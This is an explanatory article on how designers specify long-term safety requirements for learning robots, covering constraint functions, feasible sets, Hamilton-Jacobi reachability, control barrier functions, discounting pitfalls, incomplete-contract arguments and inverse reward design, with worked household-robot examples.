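# Specifying Long-Term Safety Requirements for Robots That Learn

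## What a safety requirement is for a robot that learns

A safety requirement states in words a harm that a robot must not cause or a condition that it must maintain, such as "Do not run into people" or "Keep the pan level while there is hot oil in it." Engineers have long written such requirements for industrial machines that repeat a programmed motion. A learning robot instead acquires its motions from recorded examples or from trial and error, and its designers often cannot predict what it will do in a particular room. They still have to specify in advance what it must never do, even though some harms occur long after the act that causes them and nobody has thought of some others.

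### How a robot learns to act

Suppose a home robot with a wheeled base and one arm carries pans between the stove, the table and the sink, and tidies rooms. Its *state* at any moment is the set of facts that affect what happens next: the base's position and speed, the angle of each arm joint, what the gripper holds, and where the furniture and people are. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as a wheel speed or a turn of the elbow. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Many times a second, sensors measure the robot and the room, the policy uses the measurements to choose an action, and the motors carry it out, changing what the sensors measure next.

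Those measurements cover only part of the state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A covered pan looks the same to the home robot's camera whether it is full of soup or empty.

One common way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, in simulation or in a real room, and receives a number after each, the *reward*: say, one point whenever a pan reaches the sink. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

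E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward, E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, or ten seconds ahead for a robot that takes ten steps a second, counts for about 37 percent of its full value. For an event one hour ahead, the weight is a decimal with more than 150 zeros after the point. Even a huge penalty for a house fire would have practically no influence on what the robot did an hour before the fire. A discount factor closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight, but learning then tends to become slower and less stable.

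The other common way is learning from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task, a computer records the measurements and the person's commands, and a network trains on the recordings until it produces similar commands by itself. These recordings also have a gap. According to Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, data collection concentrates on experts succeeding, partly because recording dangerous situations may require putting people and robots into them. A policy trained on a thousand successful deliveries therefore learns very little about dropped pans.

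Neither method supplies a limit on its own, so the limits have to come from another source. A reward for each delivered pan favors speed, and a demonstration shows what the person did but not why they avoided other actions.

### From a sentence to a function

For a conventional controller to check a requirement, designers must rewrite it as a *constraint*, usually a function k of the state that must not exceed zero. Suppose the requirement is "do not touch the walls". Let d(s) be the distance in meters from the robot's shell to the nearest wall, and let the designers want a margin of five centimeters. Then

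k(s) = 0.05 − d(s), and the robot must keep k(s) ≤ 0.

When the robot is 30 centimeters from the wall, k is −0.25 and the robot satisfies the constraint. At two centimeters, k is +0.03, which means the robot has violated the constraint by three centimeters. The robot can calculate k by subtraction at every step.

Constraints in the research literature have the same structure. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one that keeps a pole on a moving cart within 90 degrees of upright, with a cost that grows as the pole tips further. In another of the paper's simulated tasks, a wheeled robot crosses a room where a second robot drives around while moving its arm, and the constraint applies to the smallest distance between the two robots.

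Rewriting the requirement loses information, as the two-robot task shows. The designers sensibly chose to constrain distance, but the learning robot lacks the measurements to calculate it. It receives the other robot's hand position but not its joint angles, so the other robot's elbow can stick out more or less while the measured values stay the same. Because one set of measurements can correspond to several true distances, Günster and colleagues treat the constraint as partly random.

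More often, the measured quantity is a stand-in for the actual requirement. "Do not hurt anyone" covers a scald, a pinched finger and a fall over a pan left on the floor. A minimum distance covers only some of these, and it applies equally to a curtain and a toddler. Some requirements have no available measurement. Gao and colleagues observe that a robot's successful washing motions do not establish that a cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that cannot smell and therefore cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

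The word "never" also weakens when designers turn a requirement into a constraint. The strict form of a constraint demands k(s) ≤ 0 at every step, which nobody can enforce where chance plays a part, such as when a sensor misreads or a cat runs out. Designers then limit either the probability of a violation at each step or the expected total of violations over a whole run, and they have to choose a number for that limit. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a machine that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those might be harmless, but an error rate that looks tiny per movement may still add up to many mistakes in one household.

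### A wall, a braking distance and a blanket

Three mishaps with the home robot differ in ways that matter for everything that follows.

In the hallway, the robot touches a wall. The distance is zero and k is +0.05, so the robot's present state breaks a constraint. This is an *immediate violation*. A check at every step catches it, but only when it happens.

Now suppose the robot is half a meter from a wall and driving toward it at 1.5 meters per second. The constraint function reads −0.45, so the robot is still within its limits. But if the brakes can reduce its speed by only one meter per second each second, it needs more than 1.1 meters to stop, and it will hit the wall in under half a second even if it brakes fully. This is a *long-term violation*, meaning that the robot has broken no constraint so far but will if it continues from this state with its present policy. In this field, "long-term"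 can mean a fraction of a second. The mathematics of such states depends on the difference between being within the limits now and being able to stay there.

In the last mishap, the robot is tidying a bedroom. It picks a blanket off the floor and drapes it over the nearest clear surface, an electric heater that is switched off. The robot kept its distance from the walls, gripped gently and moved slowly, so every constraint its designers wrote has a value below zero. At six the next morning, a timer switches the heater on. This mishap involves both a *missing requirement*, a harm for which nobody wrote a constraint, and a *delayed harm*, damage that appears minutes, hours or longer after the action that caused it.

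Either of these properties of the blanket case can occur without the other. A robot that pours water onto burning oil may do harm at once, even if its list has no rule against doing so. A robot that leaves the refrigerator open may break a rule its designers wrote, though the food doesn't spoil until a day later.

Better prediction would solve the braking problem because the robot already has the relevant constraint. If it could forecast the values of k over the next second, it would see the constraint turn positive and slow down earlier. Forecasting k does not help with the blanket. The robot could correctly predict the whole night, including the fire, and still find no violation, because none of its functions covers fire. Someone or something has to supply that requirement before prediction can help.

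### Why constraints are hard to obtain

Safe reinforcement learning is the search for policies that earn reward while respecting constraints. In a paper on the subject, Günster and colleagues write that an approximate model of how a robot moves is often available. Constraints, however, depend on the task, and the paper gives three reasons why they are hard to obtain.

A constraint may be too complicated to encode as a formula. For the home robot, "do not spill the soup" depends on how liquid moves in a tilted, accelerating pan, which hardly anyone could write as a simple function of joint angles. A constraint may also be easy to define but too slow to compute. An example is the smallest gap between the robot's arm, the pan it holds and everything else in a cluttered kitchen, which the robot must recalculate many times a second. Finally, it may be "difficult to envision a priori the long-term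 safety requirements".

This last difficulty arises even with the cart and pole. The cart runs on a rail ten units long, carries a pole one unit long, and has a motor of limited strength. A rule that the pole must stay within 90 degrees of upright is easy to write. But a rule that keeps the pole *recoverable* has to combine its angle and swing with the cart's speed, the motor's strength and the remaining rail. Günster and colleagues call designing such a constraint very challenging, even in this simple setting, and a kitchen is more complex.

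The paper uses "long-term safety" more narrowly than everyday speech does. It means that a learning algorithm should account for the safety of both the current step and future trajectories, the sequences of states that follow from the present one. The tasks are balancing a pole, crossing a room and striking an air-hockey puck. This sense excludes requirements that emerge over years of use, such as when a baby is born into the household, the floor wears smooth, or the owner begins to use a walking frame. The proposed method learns to predict violations of a constraint whose value the robot receives at every step, so someone must already have decided what counts as a violation. The method therefore addresses the braking case but would miss the blanket case.

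### Robots that do many things

The list of requirements can be short for a machine with one job, and most robots in use are of this kind. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots that year, mainly for domestic use, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

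General-purpose robots are still few, and counts of humanoids, the most visible candidates, disagree. The International Federation of Robotics put 2025 sales at about 7,000, counting only robots taller than 140 centimeters and intended for commercial work other than research and entertainment. It adds that most current uses are specialized and often need a remote human operator. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, over 60 percent of them for entertainment, data production and research. It forecasts more than 50,000 for the whole year, while Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics already rents out humanoids for $30 an hour to vacuum homes, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 households,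 according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

The position paper by Sinha and colleagues, published in September 2026, explains why generalist robots enlarge the problem. They define a generalist robot as one that takes an instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with sensor measurements, and acts accordingly. Robotics has traditionally defined safety as keeping out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive forces. That definition is precise, and decades of successful methods are based on it. A generalist robot also faces *semantic hazards*, which are dangers that depend on what objects are and what they are for. The paper's examples include the blanket on the heater, peanuts served to someone with an allergy, and an uncut blueberry handed to a one-year-old.

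Sinha and colleagues place hazards along two axes instead of dividing them sharply into physical and semantic. One axis is how much the judgment depends on context, and the other is how much time passes before the harm appears. The home robot's brush with the wall and the braking case are low on both, though the harm in the braking case may take a second or so to appear. The blanket is high on both, because putting the same cloth over a chair with the same motion would be good housekeeping, and the damage takes all night to appear.

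According to the paper, semantic hazards tend to involve both longer delays and more context. The tendency holds, but some of the paper's own examples have one without the other. A blueberry can choke a child within moments, and the danger depends entirely on who is eating it. A loosened jar lid is a mechanical hazard, but it may cause a spill only much later, when the robot picks up the jar by the top. To avoid that spill, the robot needs to remember that the lid is loose more than it needs to understand what a jar is.

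Context is the harder axis for designers because a constraint can use only the information in the robot's state. If the home robot represents its surroundings as shapes and positions, no constraint can distinguish a heater from a low cabinet of the same size. The designers would first have to add to the state that the object gives off heat, that cloth burns, and that a timer may run while everyone sleeps. Sinha and colleagues call it extremely challenging to define a state that captures both the physical and the semantic side of a scene. They also write that "enumerating the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible".

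They assert this without a proof or a count, and it is easy to misread. Nearly any adult, if asked whether a blanket belongs on a heater, would answer correctly at once. The designers of the home robot had no occasion to ask, and a robot that takes any instruction in any home will face more such questions than a team can work through before the first robot ships.

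## Theory: how a robot can break no rule and already be unsafe

Mathematicians have studied problems like the home robot's braking case since the 1940s. Designers can often use control theory to compute which states lead to a violation, starting from the constraint they have already written.

### The safe set and the feasible set

The home robot's wall constraint was k(s) = 0.05 − d(s), where d(s) is the distance in meters to the nearest wall. The *safe set* contains every state in which k(s) ≤ 0. Speed does not appear in k, so the safe set includes every state in which the robot is at least five centimeters from the walls, even if it is about to ram one. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which the robot never breaks the constraint as long as it follows that policy. In the notation of Günster and colleagues, a state s is feasible under a policy π if

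k(s_t) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2, …, starting from s₀ = s and taking every action from π.

The condition for t = 0 is the definition of the safe set, so every feasible state is safe, but some safe states are not feasible.

Suppose the robot is driving down a hallway toward the end wall at 2 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 meter per second each second. A robot moving at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 2 meters. When the robot is 1.5 meters from the wall, k is −1.45, well within the limit, but no policy can prevent a collision. Even if the robot brakes fully from that moment, its squared speed at the wall will be 2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 1, so it will hit the wall one second later at 1 meter per second.

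At 2.5 meters, full braking stops the robot with half a meter to spare. If the policy waits half a second before braking, the robot travels another meter and reaches 1.5 meters, where even full braking can't stop it in time. The state at 2.5 meters is therefore feasible under a policy that brakes immediately and infeasible under the slow one. Starting at 1.5 meters, or at 2.5 meters with the slow policy, counts as a long-term violation, but a better policy would help only at 2.5 meters.

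Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same kind of example and derives the largest set that any policy can achieve. With the five-centimeter margin, it consists of the states in which

d ≥ 0.05 + v²/(2b).

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, from half a meter at 1 meter per second to 2 meters at 2 meters per second. (Control theorists often reserve the name "safe set" for this smaller set, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

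Simulation also shows that whether a state is safe depends partly on the policy. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle while braking as little as possible, with ten decisions a second. They kept the obstacle, brakes and constraint the same and varied the policy. A controller that enforced the constraint only a few steps ahead braked too late and crashed from states where earlier braking would have prevented the crash. With ten steps of look-ahead, its feasible set nearly matched the largest possible one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning still crashed from high speeds after 10 training iterations, but after 10,000 its feasible set was also close to the largest possible.

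### Three ways to write "never"

These definitions assume that the robot's actions have predictable results. Where chance plays a part, designers have to replace the hard constraint with a looser one. Günster and colleagues write the usual forms as follows, with η as the chosen limit:

- a hard constraint: k(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t
- a chance constraint: P(k(s_t) > 0) ≤ η at every step t
- an expected-cost constraint: E[ Σ γᵗ k(s_t) ] ≤ η over the whole run

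Robots that satisfy the same chance constraint can behave very differently. Suppose the allowed probability of violation per step, η, is 0.001 and the robot takes ten steps a second, or 36,000 an hour. The constraint then allows an average of 36 steps in violation per hour. If violations occur independently, the robot practically never gets through an hour without one. If they instead fill one entire hour in every thousand, the other 999 hours have none. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use a constraint that separates the two cases by requiring the robot to stay in the safe set for an entire run with probability at least 1 − δ.

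Even that form must specify when the run ends. If a robot takes ten steps per second and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of violation, the chance of a violation is about 3.5 percent over an hour, and a violation is almost certain over a year of continuous operation. This is a good reason to define long-term safety over a finite horizon, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

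The expected-cost constraint is common in safe reinforcement learning, partly because the summed cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same algorithms can handle it. It suits quantities that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charging station must stay below what the battery holds.

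A limit on expected cost works badly for injuries. Suppose the designers assign a cost of 1 to a scuffed table leg and 5,000 to a scald from hot oil, and allow an expected cost of 1 per evening. A policy that scuffs two table legs every evening has an expected cost of 2, so it fails. Another policy never scuffs anything, but it scalds someone on one evening in 10,000. Its expected cost is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5, so it passes. In 100,000 homes, that policy would scald about ten people every evening. Raising the cost of a scald to 20,000 would exclude it, but a policy that scalds someone on one evening in 50,000 would still pass.

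Summing k itself causes another problem. Because k is negative while the robot is within its limits, time spent there can cancel out violations. Ten steps at one meter from the wall add −9.5 to the sum, which more than cancels the +5 from a hundred steps of touching it, at +0.05 each. Günster and colleagues' method avoids this by counting only the positive part, max(k, 0).

Designers can tighten the constraint in several ways. Yang and colleagues point out that it again forbids every violation if the cost is never negative and the threshold is zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which the total cost must stay below the threshold with probability one instead of on average. The oil-spilling policy fails this version because its one bad evening has a cost of 5,000. Günster and colleagues limit the average cost over the worst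 outcomes. For the same policy, the average over the worst 1 percent of evenings is 50, a hundred times the ordinary average.

A small enough expected cost bounds the chance of failure. If each step in violation costs 1, without discounting, and the expected total is at most 0.01, then at most 1 percent of runs can contain a violation, because each such run adds at least 1. But limiting the expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the chance of failure, as Mestres and colleagues note. A robot that spends 500 steps in violation in one run out of a thousand has an expected total of 0.5, even though 99.9 percent of its runs contain no violation.

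### Working backward from a failure

Whichever form designers choose, a controller that only avoids failure one step at a time can still fail. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains, the robot may enter a state that is not yet a failure but from which it can no longer avoid one. The controller must therefore keep the robot inside the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. In the hallway example, the stopping distance determines the boundary of this set.

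A small version of the calculation fits on paper. Divide the hallway into cells, with the wall at cell 0, and let the robot's speed be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the robot can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves that many cells toward the wall. The designers name one failure, reaching cell 0. The calculation runs backward from there:

1. From cell 1 at speed 2 or 3, and from cell 2 at speed 3, even the hardest braking brings the robot to the wall in the next step. Mark these three states as lost.
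2. From cell 3 at speed 3, the hardest braking leads to cell 1 at speed 2, which is already lost, and keeping the speed leads straight to the wall. Mark this state as lost too.
3. Another pass finds no new lost states, so the calculation stops.

Cells 1 to 5, with four possible speeds in each, make twenty states. All twenty are in the safe set, but four are lost, and the designers did not have to think of any of those four.

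*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* extends this method to continuous motion. It assigns to each state the worst value of k that the robot will meet if it acts as well as possible from then on. In discrete steps, with s′ as the next state, this value satisfies

F(s) = max{ k(s), min over actions of F(s′) }.

If F(s) ≤ 0, the robot can stay within its limits, and if F(s) > 0, it cannot. As the time steps shrink toward zero, the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the type the method is named after.

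The method can also allow for other people and for bad luck. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two aircraft that must stay five miles apart horizontally. The calculation treats this as a game in which one aircraft tries to keep the distance and the other tries to close it. The result includes every state from which the second aircraft could get within five miles of the first, whatever the first one does. For the home robot, the opponent might be a child who pushes it. The guarantee then covers every push up to the strength the designers assumed, but not stronger ones.

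F is hard to compute because a computer usually stores it at the points of a grid, and each new variable multiplies the number of points. At 100 points per variable, distance and speed need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. The home robot's base has two position coordinates, a heading, a driving speed and a turning rate. An arm with six joints adds six angles and six speeds. Those 17 variables need 10³⁴ grid points, and including the pan or a person would add more.

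Derajić puts the practical limit of grid methods at roughly five or six variables. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so in principle moving a chair requires a new solution. In special cases, researchers can handle more variables by splitting a model into smaller linked problems, and Bansal and colleagues report such calculations for a drone model with ten variables. Derajić trained neural networks to approximate such functions for systems with up to 13 variables, but warns that a learned function is not automatically a certificate. A small error near the boundary can change the sign of F and label a lost state as safe.

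### Barrier functions

Designers don't always need the largest possible set. It may be enough to find some set that the robot can remain in, and to hold it there. A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic test to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. With the signs used here, let B(s) be a smooth function whose slope is not zero on the boundary, where B(s) = 0. The set B(s) ≤ 0 is forward invariant exactly when

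dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever B(s) = 0.

In other words, B must not be rising at the edge of the set. The plain distance constraint fails this test. When the robot drives toward the wall, k rises at a rate equal to its speed v, and the brakes cannot make v zero in an instant. A function that includes the stopping distance passes:

B(s) = 0.05 + v²/(2b) − d.

If the robot decelerates at a rate a, then dB/dt = v(1 − a/b). Full braking makes this zero, so a robot at the edge of the set can stay on the edge until it stops.

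Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, and a robot that brakes only there has to brake as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* spreads the effort out. In its simplest version, the robot must always have an available action for which

dB/dt ≤ −αB(s), with α a positive number.

B may rise quickly far inside the set, but only slowly near the boundary. With α = 1 and a speed of 2 meters per second, a robot with two meters to spare beyond its stopping distance and margin does not have to brake. It must decelerate by at least 0.5 meters per second each second with one meter to spare, by 0.75 with half a meter, and by the full 1 with nothing to spare.

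A *safety filter* applies this condition to a policy that somebody else trained. If the policy's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does. For example, if the policy calls for a deceleration of 0.3 with one meter left, the filter sends the motors 0.5 instead.

Ames and colleagues prove that if B is a control barrier function, any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the condition keeps the robot in the set. Conversely, if some controller can keep the robot in a closed and bounded set, the function that defines the set satisfies the condition there. They add that such controllers drive the robot back if noise pushes it out, but this requires strong enough motors and brakes. At 1.5 meters from the wall and 2 meters per second, B is +0.55, and the condition requires a deceleration of 1.275 meters per second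 squared, but the brakes provide only 1.

B has to be constructed separately, because the theorems do not provide it. In the hallway it comes from school physics, but Derajić describes constructing it as difficult in general. A valid B can still be overly cautious. In the braking simulations by Yang and colleagues, one barrier function in effect required the vehicle to keep ten times its stopping distance. It prevented crashes from a much smaller set of starting states than a less cautious function did, and it made the vehicle brake immediately where the other let it drive on for a while.

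### One number for the violations ahead

Günster and colleagues use a different function, which describes what will happen under the robot's present policy instead of the best possible one. Their *feasibility value function* is the expected discounted sum of future violations:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ max(k(s_t), 0) ], starting from s₀ = s.

If V(s) is zero, the robot will not break the constraint from s onward, so s is feasible. When nothing is random, V(s) = max(k(s), 0) + γV(s′), so V is easy to calculate backward from the end of a run.

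Suppose the robot's policy moves it slowly into a wall, backs it off and then parks it. With γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

| Step | Distance (m) | k | max(k, 0) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.0677 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.0684 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.0691 |
| 3 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0698 |
| 4 | 0.03 | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0200 |
| 5, parked | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

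At step 4, V is 0.02 because no violations follow. At step 3, it is 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0698, and at each earlier step it is 0.99 times its value at the next step. In the first three rows, k is negative while V is positive, which indicates a long-term violation. The robot is 20 centimeters from the wall at both step 1 and step 5, but V differs because at step 1 the robot is still moving toward the wall. If the policy stopped the robot at 10 centimeters, V would be zero from the start.

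The recursion needs only a record of states and violations, without a grid, so a neural network can learn V from experience.

Discounting can make a state that leads to a violation pass as feasible. In exact arithmetic, it does not change which states have V = 0, because a future violation always keeps some positive weight. But a network's estimates are never exactly zero, as Günster and colleagues observe, so designers have to accept every state with V below some small threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a single violation of size 1 lies ahead. From 100 steps away, V is still 0.37. Beyond 458 steps, or about 46 seconds at ten steps a second, V is below the threshold and the state passes as feasible. A violation an hour ahead has so little weight that the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks round it to zero.

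A larger discount factor would give later violations more weight, but it would also make V harder to learn. To keep half the weight of a violation an hour ahead, γ would have to be about 0.99998. The largest possible value of V would then rise from 100 times the worst single violation to about 52,000 times, and the network would have to learn small differences over that whole range. Longer time steps would also help. With one step a minute and γ = 0.99, a violation an hour ahead keeps 55 percent of its weight, but a robot that decides only once a minute cannot brake in time to avoid a wall.

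Discounting can affect reachability calculations even more directly. Yang and colleagues give a common discounted version for a fixed policy:

F(s) = (1 − γ)k(s) + γ max{ k(s), F(s′) }.

F approaches the true function as γ approaches 1. For γ = 0.99, take a constraint k whose value stays at −1 until it jumps to +0.05 and remains there. Four steps before the jump, F is still positive, at about 0.009. Five steps before, it is −0.001, so the calculation classifies the state as safe even though an unavoidable violation is only half a second away. This happens because the current value of k, −1, outweighs the small future violation.

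### What designers still have to supply

There is a good case for computing long-term requirements instead of having designers write them. Yang and colleagues prove that a state belongs to the largest feasible set exactly when some policy can satisfy k ≤ 0 at every future step. The set therefore depends only on the constraint, the way the robot moves and the limits of its motors, with no further judgment about what counts as harm. Once designers have written "do not touch the walls", the calculation produces "do not exceed 1.7 meters per second at a distance of 1.5 meters" and all the other rules like it.

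This removes part of the difficulty of writing a rule that keeps the pole on its cart recoverable. The system has only four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 100 million points, which an ordinary computer can store. The designers would specify two failures, a fallen pole and a cart at the end of its rail, and supply a model of how the cart and pole move.

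The theory can also handle long delays in principle. Suppose the home robot's state included the blanket, the heater and the timer, and its failure set included fire. Under a policy that parks the robot until morning, the state would become infeasible as soon as the gripper released the blanket onto the heater, hours before the timer switched the heater on.

However, the calculation needs an accurate model. At 3 meters from the wall and 2 meters per second, the home robot can stop with almost a meter to spare. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 4 meters to stop and hits the wall at 1 meter per second. Designers can assume that every floor is wet, but then the robot moves slowly on dry floors too. Good models are harder to get for tasks with a lot of contact, such as pushing, gripping and inserting. In their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*,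 Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find that safe control provides rigorous tools when there is a model of the dynamics, but that formal support for long, contact-rich tasks is weak.

The state also has to include every fact that matters to safety, but adding the missing ones would make the grid too large. Three more variables, for the cloth, the heat and the timer, would multiply the number of grid points by a million.

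Finally, someone has to specify which states count as failures. Mathematically, this set "can be defined arbitrarily" (*A Learnable Safety Measure*, 2019), so the calculation is still correct if the choice is bad. An incomplete choice can even make the robot more dangerous. At the edge of the feasible set in the hallway, the computed action is full braking. If the robot is carrying a nearly full pan of hot oil, full braking may throw the oil onto the person walking beside it. The maneuver would still satisfy the only constraint in the calculation, since the robot stops five centimeters from the wall.

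## Theory: why a list of requirements stays incomplete

Designers can use control theory to work out the consequences of a constraint, but they still have to list the failures they want to prevent. Researchers in AI, economics and law have argued for decades that nobody can complete such a list. Some of their arguments are stronger than others, and safety engineers reject part of the conclusion.

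### The rowboat and the dunce

An early version of this problem arose in attempts to write common sense as logic. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy considers the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. Adding enough such conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, yet "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated". McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

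Safety requirements have the same problem. The home robot may lay a blanket on any clear surface unless the surface is hot, will be hot later, is wet with bleach, or is the lid of a fish tank, and most readers could add another exception.

McCarthy also describes a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. An imagined solver, the "dunce", proposes crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzle's author rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle's original text excludes none of these possibilities, yet ordinary solvers never consider them.

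McCarthy's partial answer is *circumscription*, a formal rule for concluding that the only things with some property are those that must have it given the known facts. A program can then use the rule "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it" and assume that nothing does until an obstacle, such as a leak, is added to the known facts. McCarthy accepts that for a real river this conclusion is only a conjecture.

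It is dangerous for a robot to assume that an action is safe unless its stored facts show a danger. If those facts include nothing about heaters, the robot will conclude that a heater is a safe place for a blanket. But if it refused to act until it had ruled out every danger, it couldn't put the blanket anywhere.

The argument rests on examples, not a proof, and it fails in a small enough world. In the hallway grid, for example, designers can check all twenty states one by one. The argument gets stronger as the number of different situations grows.

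### Contracts with gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a robot's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what follows from every action in every circumstance, and economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

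Lack of foresight is only one reason a list of requirements stays incomplete. People who draft contracts also leave out events they did think of, because covering them would cost too much or because no court could verify the facts. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Robot designers can leave gaps for the same reasons. Leaving one on purpose is reasonable if the first accident will be minor, such as a scuffed table leg, but not if it may be as serious as a house fire.

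The paper's main example is a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. When a vase of water stands in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases, because law and custom cover what the contract leaves out. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need a robot that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that counts this against taking them. They do not suggest writing the community's norms into the robot, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

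The comparison explains well why gaps are normal, but it is less useful for closing them. Courts fill gaps after the damage, and they influence workers in advance only because workers do not want to pay. The paper concedes that such outside penalties seem hard to transfer to a machine. Workers also avoid only the harms they recognize. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that mixes bleach and ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen, and a person who had never heard of the danger might do the same under any contract. However, the paper that makes the comparison dates from 2018, before large language models had learned much of what people write about acceptable behavior.

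*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further, suggesting that even one person's preferences rarely form a coherent whole, so there may be no complete list in anyone's head to write down. This is hardly a problem for fire, which no household wants, but it is for questions such as whether the robot should put medicine out of a child's reach if a sick adult then can't reach it either.

### Treating the reward as evidence

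A robot could also consider the circumstances in which people wrote its instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with those terrains in mind, and it contains no penalty for lava. When the robot comes to lava, it drives straight through if it takes the reward literally.

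With *inverse reward design*, the robot treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wanted:

1. The robot stores her written reward, w̃, together with the training map for which she designed it.
2. It considers many candidates, w, for the reward she really had in mind.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how well the behavior that w̃ produces on the training map would score under w. It assumes that P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β × expected score), where a larger β means a more competent designer.
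4. Bayes' rule converts these values into a probability for each candidate.
5. On a new map, the robot chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible candidates.

Alice's map contains no lava, so a candidate that punishes lava heavily gets the same score in step 3 as one that rewards it. Her reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Suppose a robot loses one point for each ordinary step. A short route has four ordinary steps and two steps across lava, and a detour has ten ordinary steps. Taken literally, Alice's reward gives −4 for the lava route and −10 for the detour. Suppose also that a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 points. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes the average score still crosses the lava. A cautious robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the lava route could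 score −4 − 40 = −44.

The robot would take the same detour around a field of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. The result also depends on the range of candidate values. If they ranged only from −2 to +2 per step, the worst case for the lava route would be −8, and the robot would cross.

In simulations where lava covered 5 percent of the test maps, the method reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered it. It did so even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 unlabeled numbers for each cell. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labeled some lava as target.

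The method assumes that the robot knows which settings the designer considered, that the written reward works well in those settings, and that something close to the true reward is among the candidates. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes a designer who approximately solves the reward design problem for one fixed training environment. Delayed harm can undermine these assumptions. Suppose the home robot's designers did test it in bedrooms with heaters, but ended each test once the room was tidy. They would have seen blankets on heaters but no fire, and kept the reward. The robot would then infer that they approve of blankets on heaters.

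### What happens to the values left out

Incomplete instructions can also do harm in familiar settings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics that a strong incentive for a measured task draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem solving.

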